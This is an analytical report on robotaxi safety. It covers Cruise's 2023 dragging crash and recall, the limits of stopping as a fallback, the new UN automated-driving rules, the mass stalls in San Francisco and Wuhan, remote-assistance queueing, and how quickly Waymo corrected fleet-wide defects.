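Cruise spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to see whether the same thing could happen again. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), an earlier version of the filing. One car would not drive that far in its working life, but if 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, such a collision would happen once every three and a half months to three years.

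Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, 24 days after the crash, and filed the recall on 7 November. The recall covered 950 units of its driving software, all of which had the defect. Cruise updated the collision detection subsystem, which detects a crash and determines what the car does next. It stated that a car with the update would have stayed where it was after the 2 October crash. It installed the update first in its human-supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to the road. Cruise did not explain in the filing whether the update made the software better at detecting a person under the car or just less likely to move the car after a crash. Making the software less likely to move the car would be easier and would also help in other crashes that the software misclassifies.

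### Four assumptions behind a stop

A designer who treats a stop as the safe outcome assumes that the system has correctly identified its own state. In San Francisco, the software wrongly registered a side collision, and the pullover was a reasonable response to that kind of collision. No component failure had set off an alarm. Duplicate hardware would not necessarily have helped, because two computers running the same software on the same sensor data would probably have made the same mistake. Better testing can reduce such errors, but Marko and colleagues argue that designers can never list every situation a vehicle will meet. Even on a motorway, where conditions are comparatively simple, designers may not anticipate a cyclist who should not be there.

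The stopping place must also be safe. Cruise's software normally treated a place out of traffic as safer than a traffic lane, which is sensible after a minor collision. In this case, the lane was the safest place because any movement would injure the woman further. How safe a place is therefore depends on who is near or under the car as well as on the road, so a car cannot judge it from a map alone.

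Moving out of the lane is meant to protect people from the next vehicle. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but about 120 metres from 120 km/h. On a straight city street, most drivers would see a stopped car from at least 33 metres away. On a motorway, they may not see a car stopped just past a bend or in fog until it is too late to stop. The robotaxi was on a city street, and its pullover exposed the woman to a certain danger to reduce the risk of a collision from behind, which did not happen.

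The last assumption is that help arrives before the car does anything else. Remote staff seem to have learned of the dragging quickly, but the manoeuvre lasted four seconds, which left them almost no time to understand what they were seeing and stop the car. Koopman suggests that the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. That would have given staff a chance to prevent the dragging, but only if the software detected that the car had hit a pedestrian and the staff could see enough of the scene to know that she was under it. He also criticises Cruise for removing safety drivers while the technology was still in development. A safety driver would have heard and felt the impact, but even an attentive one might have needed much of those four seconds to react.

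### The case for stopping anyway

In the San Francisco crash, the robotaxi had already stopped before it began dragging the woman, so the crash is a weaker argument against stopping than it first appears. If the robotaxi had stayed still, she would have suffered only the injuries from the two impacts. When NHTSA described the defect in its recall acknowledgement, it made the more general point that further movement after a crash can add to an injury or cause another crash.

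A stationary car cannot run anyone over, and if another vehicle hits it, the energy of the collision comes from that vehicle. It also stays in one place, where people can find it and switch it off. A car that keeps driving with a known fault may meet new hazards at every junction, and its software may be least reliable just when it needs to deal with them.

This defence weakens the longer the car has to wait for help. Suppose help takes 20 minutes to arrive and a parking place is one minute's drive away. If a crash would be equally bad in either case, stopping in the lane is safer only if each minute of driving with the fault is more than 20 times as risky as each minute of standing there. Driving would easily be that risky for a car that can no longer detect what is ahead, but probably not for one that has lost one of several overlapping sensors, which should therefore drive to the parking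 place.

No published count seems to separate driverless cars struck after a fallback stop from those struck while waiting at a traffic light. Cruise acknowledged part of the danger in a second recall, which concerned cars that braked unexpectedly. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* stated that such braking could increase the risk of a collision with a road user following close behind. This supports gentle stops over sudden ones, but it does not show how often anyone hits a car that has already been standing for several minutes.

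### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers cars with a person available to take over. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for broader rules that include fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. The new rules consist of two texts with largely the same technical content. One is a draft UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation for countries that write their own rules, including the United States.

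Regulation 185 is not yet in force, although many announcements called the rules adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the draft will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object. The global text does not directly bind American companies. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of that text into national law, or explain in writing why it cannot.

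The new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" for what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two types of system. One needs a fallback user, and must check that the user is ready before handing over control. If no fallback user is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. The other type operates without a fallback user. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE argued in an April 2026 proposal that the guidance should give both types the same aim when they leave their design domain, to stop in a safe location and obey the traffic rules.

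The rules specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition but leave the manufacturer to decide how it gets there and where it stops, according to proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The vehicle should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on. Acceptable places could include its current lane, the shoulder, a point beyond the motorway exit or the nearest parking spot. This flexibility makes sense because no single manoeuvre suits every fault and every road. It also means that an approval is of little help in predicting which manoeuvre a car will make.

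Regulators will instead judge the manufacturer's reasoning. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, monitoring in service and the safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, than on tests with a fixed pass mark. UN News (2026) reports that auditors must examine the safety management system and that manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment. An auditor could ask how Cruise's software distinguished a side collision from a person under the car, which a standard braking test would not reveal, but someone would first have to think of that question.

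A January 2026 draft of the global text was more specific, requiring a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directed it to move. This rule would have prevented the San Francisco dragging if the software had recognised a collision of any kind. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, objected that the wording seemed to assume such an agent would be close by immediately. Emergency services in many parts of the country take much longer to arrive. The objection is reasonable when a car is blocking a tunnel or a railway crossing. Koopman's proposal would allow remote staff to release the car sooner, but they would have to rely on what their cameras show.

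The reporting rules also have a gap. A manufacturer must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. But SAE pointed out in April 2026, in a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the text did not require a report when the vehicle reached that condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. The draft has separate reporting thresholds for injuries and serious damage, so a crash like Cruise's would still be reported, but a car that stopped on a railway crossing and was towed clear before the next train might not be.

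## What happens when a whole fleet stops at once?

A driverless car that stops in a lane holds up the drivers behind it until remote staff answer its request or a crew arrives. Staff and crews can keep up as long as few cars need help at the same time. But a single cause can stop hundreds of cars at once, while the number of people who can help stays the same. Such failures happened in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, three months later.

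### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was operating on a Saturday when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases, the car asks remote assistance to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer before moving. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

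Waymo (2026) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, a timeline of the day. The city's transport agency added records from firefighters, bus drivers and 911 dispatchers in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings together give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals are already dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
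| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation, finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it so that other crews can get in |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power; 911 dispatchers start calling its hotline for emergency services |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and answers take longer |
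| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells driverless car companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 p.m. | With a Waymo car blocking Grant Avenue and a second fire unit stuck behind it, dispatchers call the hotline; ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and hurries to park its cars or call them back |
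| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stalled driverless cars than at any other time that day |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

Waymo suspended the service nearly an hour after requests surged and more than three and a half hours after firefighters moved the car at the substation. At 2:20 p.m., that car could have looked like an isolated case. By the time the pattern was clear, suspending the service could prevent new trips but not free the cars already stuck. Cars returning to the depot also had to cross dark junctions in heavy traffic, which probably helps explain why reports peaked after the suspension. A company spokesperson publicly announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m., Mission Local (2025) reported.

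### How many cars stalled, and for how long

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the area without power at some point. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car on average, that met California's definition of a stoppage event, in which a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, which numbered at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA's account of a public hearing mistakenly gives the number of stops, over 1,500, as the number of stalled robotaxis.

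Waymo points out that the count includes cars caught in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how many stops the dark signals caused. But the count also doesn't distinguish two-minute stops from hour-long ones, and the long stops did most of the harm. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. In January, the company had withheld the number of stops as confidential and told the commission only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the total three weeks later.

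San Francisco counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports involved several cars. In seven incidents, a stalled Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was 41 minutes late. SFMTA believes these figures are far too low because staff put their normal duties ahead of writing reports. It also concedes that nobody can cleanly separate the harm caused by the cars from that caused by the blackout.

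The hotline calls are easier to attribute to the cars. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. With 911 calls about 40% above the daily average, the stalled cars took up the time of people who were needed elsewhere. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo himself. The company had some warning of this weakness. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same line and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

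Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Smith argues that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. Even if a remote agent correctly tells one car to proceed, it can't move while the car in front is waiting for a different agent.

### Why remote assistance fails suddenly

In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo said its remote assistance system matches each car's request with a free agent who has the right certification. The agent usually replies within seconds, then returns to a general pool to wait for another car's request. The car's software can reject the advice, and it resolves most questions before an agent replies. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's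 *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, which is enough only because most cars need no help at any given moment.

A simple queueing model shows what happens when they do. Suppose *N* cars share *c* agents and each request takes an agent *s* minutes. After an answer, a car drives for *Z* minutes before it sends another request. The response time *R* is the wait for an agent plus the agent's own work. If every agent is busy, together they complete *c/s* requests a minute. Each car sends one request every *Z + R* minutes, so the fleet sends *N/(Z + R)* a minute. In a steady state the two rates are equal, which gives:

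*R = N·s/c − Z*

If the formula gives less than *s*, some agents are idle and the response time is about *s*. Mathematicians call this system a closed queue because the number of cars is fixed and a waiting car sends no new requests. The next table uses illustrative values of 800 cars, 70 agents and half a minute per request.

| Minutes between a car's requests (*Z*) | Agents needed to avoid a queue | Response time in minutes (*R*) |
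|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 38 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 62 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 89 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 160 | 3.7 |

As the interval between requests falls from 20 minutes to six, the agents' workload triples but the cars wait no longer than before, so a manager who monitors only response times would not notice the extra work. At an interval of about 5.2 minutes, all the agents are busy, and each further minute taken off the interval adds a minute to every wait. At an interval of two minutes, each request keeps a car standing for 3.7 minutes, which exceeds California's two-minute threshold. If the confusing scenes also take twice as long to judge, the response time rises to 9.4 minutes.

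This is why Waymo's new internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals is a good correction. The increase is visible before any queue forms. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context so that they send fewer requests, and this lengthens *Z*. Hiring agents would raise *c*, but not within an hour, and answering faster would shorten *s* at the risk of more mistakes. In January 2026, a few weeks after the blackout, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information, according to federal investigators cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Sending fewer requests is also risky, because a car that crosses a dark junction without confirmation will sometimes cross when an agent would have told it to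 wait.

The illustrative values do not reproduce the queue that formed in San Francisco. Even if all of the roughly 7,000 crossings had happened in one hour and each had produced a request, the cars would have sent about 117 requests a minute, and 70 agents taking half a minute each can handle 140. Fewer agents may have been available, since the pool also serves other cities and not every agent is certified for every request. Requests may have taken longer than half a minute, or cars stuck in traffic may have sent more of them. Outsiders cannot tell which of these caused the queue, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene.

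His report discusses latency, the time a signal takes to travel between a car and an agent, at length. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds one way for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. The agents don't steer the cars, so this difference matters little. During the blackout, cars waited far longer for a free agent than a signal takes to reach one.

The model also leaves out the slowest kinds of help. With the values above, no car could wait more than 5.7 minutes for an answer, even if cars sent new requests as soon as they got answers, but the ambulance lost 40 minutes. Dispatchers asked at 5:28 p.m. for the car blocking it to be moved, and 27 minutes later they were still asking when a field team would arrive. A field team has to drive to each car through traffic that the stalled cars have helped create.

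### The Wuhan stoppage of 31 March 2026

Baidu, the Chinese search company, runs a driverless taxi service called Apollo Go, and Wuhan was one of its largest markets. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police there began receiving reports that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. There was no blackout this time, and other traffic was moving normally.

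Some of the cars stopped on elevated ring roads, where traffic is fast and a person on foot has nowhere to go. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger named Lu whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". The Hong Kong report *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* (HK01) adds that his car drove itself to the shoulder a little after 10 p.m., after he had been stuck for nearly two hours. If his account is right, the car had first stopped well before the first call to the police. He was still afraid to get out, and left only after 11 p.m., when police and a driver from the company reached him.

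One livestreamer in a stalled Baidu robotaxi in Wuhan needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which told him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to a safe place, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers*. Another passenger pressed the emergency button on the roof of the car, reached an agent within seconds and walked away.

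Police reported no injuries. Videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind, and *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, mentions several such collisions. A car that stops in a fast lane is in danger of being hit this way, and with about a hundred cars standing in the road, it was largely luck that nobody was hurt.

A shortage of field staff would be enough to explain waits this long. Suppose a company has ten crews within reach, each needs 20 minutes to get to a car and move it, and 100 cars stop at once. The last passenger waits three hours and 20 minutes, and the average passenger an hour and 50 minutes. These figures are invented, but a company with enough crews for only a few breakdowns a night would have similar waits.

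### What caused it

Wuhan police called the cause a "system failure" in their first notice and said the investigation was continuing. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed to a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers rather than a fault in the driving software. The 凤凰网 column states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and that this triggered a built-in rule to stop where they were. The column names no source for this explanation, though it fits the recorded message in Lu's car.

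Neither Baidu nor the authorities appear to have confirmed this explanation. On 2 April, a Wuhan transport official promised that the findings would be made public. Five months later, Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's report on the service's return, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If the lost connection caused the stop, designers had chosen that response in advance. Lu's car eventually reached the shoulder by itself, so it could probably still steer and detect the traffic around it. Zhu says that cars in that situation should pull over. Waymo told the Senate that its cars can do this, and that if they lose contact with remote assistance, they keep driving until they find an appropriate place. The San Francisco blackout did not test that claim, because the cars there had a connection and were waiting for a person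 to respond.

### China's response

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. Early in April, three ministries called in officials from the cities that host driverless taxis or pilot projects and told them to carry out full reviews. By the end of the month, China had stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 林 in *百度蘿蔔快跑集體癱瘓 中國暫停發放自駕車新牌照*. Under the freeze, no company could enlarge its fleet, begin new tests or enter another city. This included Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide, though their existing services kept running. Although the freeze held up the whole industry over one company's failure, it was defensible because regulators did not yet know whether other fleets would respond to a lost connection in the same way.

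The lasting change may come from a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems, whose drafters finished the version for approval on 16 June. According to the 凤凰网 column's summary, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the system on board must carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself and may not leave the problem to remote staff. This would cover an overloaded help desk as well as a broken connection, so it is relevant to both stoppages. But if stopping in the lane still counts as reasonable, a fleet could comply with the standard and repeat what happened in Wuhan.

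凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that passengers could book rides again in three outlying districts by early August. FintecDaily found that users in one district completed trips, while in another the app accepted orders but no car came. In November, local authorities said that Apollo Go was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return of its commercial pilot, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) in the Chinese business magazine 虎嗅网. Full service had still not returned almost eight months after the stoppage, which left the cars standing in the road for a few hours.

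### How many stalled cars cut a city apart

A road with several lanes stays open until stalled cars block all of them at about the same point. In *Cyberphysical risks of hacked internet-connected vehicles* (2019), Skanda Vivek and three fellow physicists simulated traffic after many cars suddenly stopped, calculated how likely a road was to be blocked this way, and applied the result to the street map of Manhattan. When 20% of the cars stalled at rush hour, the street network broke into small, disconnected pieces, and nobody could cross the city. At 10%, traffic was already slow enough to delay emergency vehicles. The physicists were studying hacking, but cars stalled by a malfunction would block lanes in the same way.

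A simplified version of the calculation shows why the effect is so uneven. Each lane of a city block is divided into 20 positions, and each position holds a stalled car with probability *p*, independently of the others. The block is closed if stalled cars stand side by side across every lane, which has probability 1 − (1 − *pᵏ*)²⁰ for *k* lanes.

| Lanes in one direction | Chance of closure, *p* = 5% | Chance of closure, *p* = 10% |
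|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 88% |
| 2 | 5% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2% |

Doubling the number of stalled cars makes a two-lane block almost four times as likely to close and a three-lane block about eight times as likely. A small fleet's failures can therefore cause little disruption for years, while those of a fleet a few times larger close main roads. The risk depends on stalled cars as a share of all cars on the road. If one company's cars made up 40% of traffic, half of them would have to stall to reach the 20% level in the Manhattan model.

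No robotaxi fleet is close to that size, but San Francisco and Wuhan still had serious disruption. The model doesn't account for this partly because it assumes that cars stall at random places. In San Francisco, many stalled at junctions, where one car can block several directions at once. Drivers were also coping with traffic lights that were out, so the streets had little spare capacity. The model probably underestimates the harm from a failure that stops cars where the network is most vulnerable.

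### The 50.2 Hz problem

German engineers had already dealt with a fleet of solar installations that were safe individually but risky together. Europe's electricity grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency rises when power plants supply more electricity than people use. In the mid-2000s, German rules required small solar installations to disconnect immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was a sensible precaution for a single roof, and the combined effect was negligible while solar power was rare.

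Hundreds of thousands of households and farms installed solar panels whose inverters, the devices that connect them to the grid, were all set to switch off at the same grid frequency. By about 2011, a small rise in frequency on a sunny day could have switched off many gigawatts of solar power at once. European grid operators keep about three gigawatts in reserve to cover a sudden loss. A larger loss would have made the frequency fall sharply and could have caused widespread blackouts, even though every inverter would have been working as designed.

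The remedy was to stop the inverters from all disconnecting at the same frequency. New installations had to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose above 50.2 hertz, and disconnect only at 51.5. A 2012 ordinance then required owners and grid operators to modify about 300,000 existing installations, starting with the largest. If an inverter could not reduce its output gradually, technicians could set it to disconnect at a different frequency from nearby inverters, so that the installations would shut off one after another. The final deadline was the end of 2014, about three years after engineers had established how serious the danger was.

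Driverless fleets could borrow both ideas. Cars that lose their connection could keep driving for different lengths of time, or until each reaches a shoulder, so that they do not all stop on the same ring road within the same minute. Waymo's blackout marking resembles the gradual reduction, since it lowers the load each car places on the shared staff. A company can also update its cars' software much faster than technicians could visit 300,000 roofs. Noticing the problem beforehand is harder, because a single car, like a single inverter, responds correctly when tested.

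### California's rules for emergencies

California passed a law covering part of this problem, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024, but its main provisions apply only from 1 July 2026, after the blackout. It requires driverless car companies to maintain a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and to fit their cars with a two-way voice link, so that an official beside a car can speak to a remote operator. Officials may also send a company an electronic message that marks out an emergency area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

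On 20 December, the city sent its first message about the Grant Avenue fire at 5:32 p.m., so the new rule would have given Waymo until 5:34 to instruct its cars. That would have helped with cars that were still moving and had not yet reached the area. It would have done less for a car already standing at a dark signal or behind another stalled robotaxi, because the company has two minutes to send the instruction but the rule doesn't limit how long the car can take to leave. Dispatchers had also been left on hold, and a dedicated telephone line helps only if enough people answer it.

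San Francisco has asked the utilities commission to go further by requiring companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets, consult local agencies about them and test them in joint exercises, including on the road if a city requests it. The city also wants the number, length and location of stoppages made public. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the current rulemaking needed to address, and pointed to the corrections it had already made. But those corrections deal with dark traffic signals, and the city is also planning for a major earthquake, which could bring down the mobile network, start fires and close evacuation routes in the same hour. A joint exercise could show whether several hundred cars can clear a street under those conditions, which Waymo can't learn from its experience with power cuts.

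## How long does a defect shared by a robotaxi fleet last before it is corrected?

Waymo's service was running again the day after the San Francisco blackout. A defect in the driving software usually lasts longer, because every car has it until the company finds the cause, writes a fix and installs it across the fleet. When Waymo files a recall with NHTSA, it must describe and date these steps. Although the company writes these filings itself, they are the best public record of how quickly a robotaxi company corrects its mistakes.

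The response to a shared defect can be measured over three periods, each starting at the first known event. Time to notice ends when the company recognises a defect rather than an isolated mistake. Time to restrict ends when the company limits where or when the cars drive. Time to a working remedy ends when every car has a correction that stops the problem. The recall date is a poor guide to any of these periods, because Waymo has filed some recalls months after updating its last car and others before it had a remedy.

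| Defect | First known event | Recognised | First restriction | Recall filed | Remedy installed | Events | Vehicles | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed truck | 11 Dec 2023 | By 15 Dec 2023 | None | Feb 2024 | 20 Dec 2023 to 12 Jan 2024 | 2 collisions | 444 | 0 |
| Gates and chains | 4 Dec 2022 | By May 2024 | None reported | 12 May 2025 | 7 Nov to 26 Dec 2024 | 16 collisions | 1,212 | 0 |
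| School buses | 22 Sept 2025 | Oct 2025 | None | 10 Dec 2025 | 5 to 17 Nov 2025, but violations continued | 12 citations | 3,067 | 0 |
| Flooded roads | 20 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 6 May 2026 | In development at filing | 1 car swept away | 3,791 | 0 |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 Apr 2026 | From 20 Apr 2026 | After the 20 Apr review began | 12 June 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026, but entries resumed | 13 entries | 3,871 | None reported |
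| Closed freeway lanes | Oct 2026 | By Nov 2026 | 11 Nov 2026 | 19 Nov 2026 | In development at filing | 11 entries | 4,488 | 0 |

Two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup a few minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it backwards, at an angle across two lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* records that the software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo told the regulator four days later and began installing a correction five days after that, according to Waymo (2024). The correction was similarly quick after an empty car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) dates the corrected software to eight days after that crash.

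The defect involving gates and chains took far longer to correct, with almost 25 months between the first listed collision and the last car's update. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo states that it had already identified such barriers as an area for improvement when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. Nobody was hurt in the 16 collisions, which may be why the company improved the software gradually instead of rushing out a correction.

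These intervals don't include the time a defect existed before anyone saw it cause trouble. The flood recall covers systems produced since March 2022, four years before the event that led to the recall.

### School buses

Waymo designed its software to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

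The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early, but the company identified this as the first known case only later. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped bus, close to students getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the investigators thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

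Most of the evidence came from the school district in Austin, Texas, which by 20 November had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. In January, a Waymo car passed a bus whose stop arms had cameras that film drivers who fail to stop. Without such cameras, a car that passes a bus and hits no one is unlikely to appear in any public record.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in these incidents. On 30 October, the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it installed the fix in stages from 5 to 17 November. The last car received it 56 days after the first known incident.

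The district told Waymo in writing that five violations had happened after the company's reassuring letter of 5 November, Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025) reported. It asked Waymo to stay off the roads while students were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to stop operating during those hours, a district spokesman said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

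Those five violations are weak evidence that the correction failed, because some cars did not have it until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo* (2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. That makes 19 in roughly the first three months of the school year and five in the next eight weeks, which included the winter holidays. The violations continued, though probably less often.

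One of them, on 12 January, was the case in which a remote agent misinformed the car. The car had stopped and sent the agent a query about whether the bus had active signals, and the agent answered "No", according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. Correcting the November software could not prevent the agent's error. Waymo may therefore have fixed the flaw described in its recall while children boarding a bus still faced the same danger.

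In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 cars, and most of the known violations happened after the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The higher count afterwards is only limited evidence that the correction failed, because the defect had been widespread for only about two months before it, while the period afterwards lasted a year. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If the problem did end then, a working remedy took at least five months, although part of the period without citations fell in the summer holidays.

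Confirming a correction takes longer than installing it. If a fleet drives *M* miles without an event, and events are independent, the true rate is below about 3/*M* with 95% confidence. Waymo linked this defect to 12 citations over 50 days, or one per 1.2 million miles at two million miles a week. It would take about 3.6 million miles without a violation, or just under two weeks of driving, to show that the rate had fallen, and about 36 million miles, or 18 weeks, to show a tenfold reduction. These figures are rough, because most of those miles are nowhere near a school bus and a violation is counted only if someone sees it. Even on these generous assumptions, Waymo could not have demonstrated a tenfold improvement before late March.

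### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, and the car slowed down but did not stop. The flood swept the car away without injuring anyone, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Waymo restricted all 3,791 cars in its fleet the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The company decided on a recall four days later and was still developing the final remedy when it submitted the report.

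Published dates for the recall differ. The form is dated 6 May, but NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), gives 1 May as the date of Waymo's report. Electrek (2026) put the filing on 30 April and described the recall as handled entirely by an over-the-air software update, omitting that Waymo's action by then was to keep its cars away from likely floods.

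A restriction can be quick because engineers only need to describe the conditions in which the mistake might happen again, without finding out why the software made it. For floods, though, they have to predict where the water will be. A rule that keeps cars off certain roads during heavy rain will miss a flood on a road that nobody thought was at risk. In May, Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April restriction had reached every car within a day but had not solved the problem.

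### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in late 2025. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The company began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet received information about closures and responded to them.

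On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, told CBS News in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that he had thought he and his fiancée would die when their car sped through a construction zone with police chasing it.

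Twelve of the 13 entries in this recall happened on two days. Waymo restricted the cars the day after the second cluster. That is fast for a company, but it can't prevent a cluster, because several cars may approach the same confusing cones within hours. Only halting the cars after the first mistake can protect the workers from the rest.

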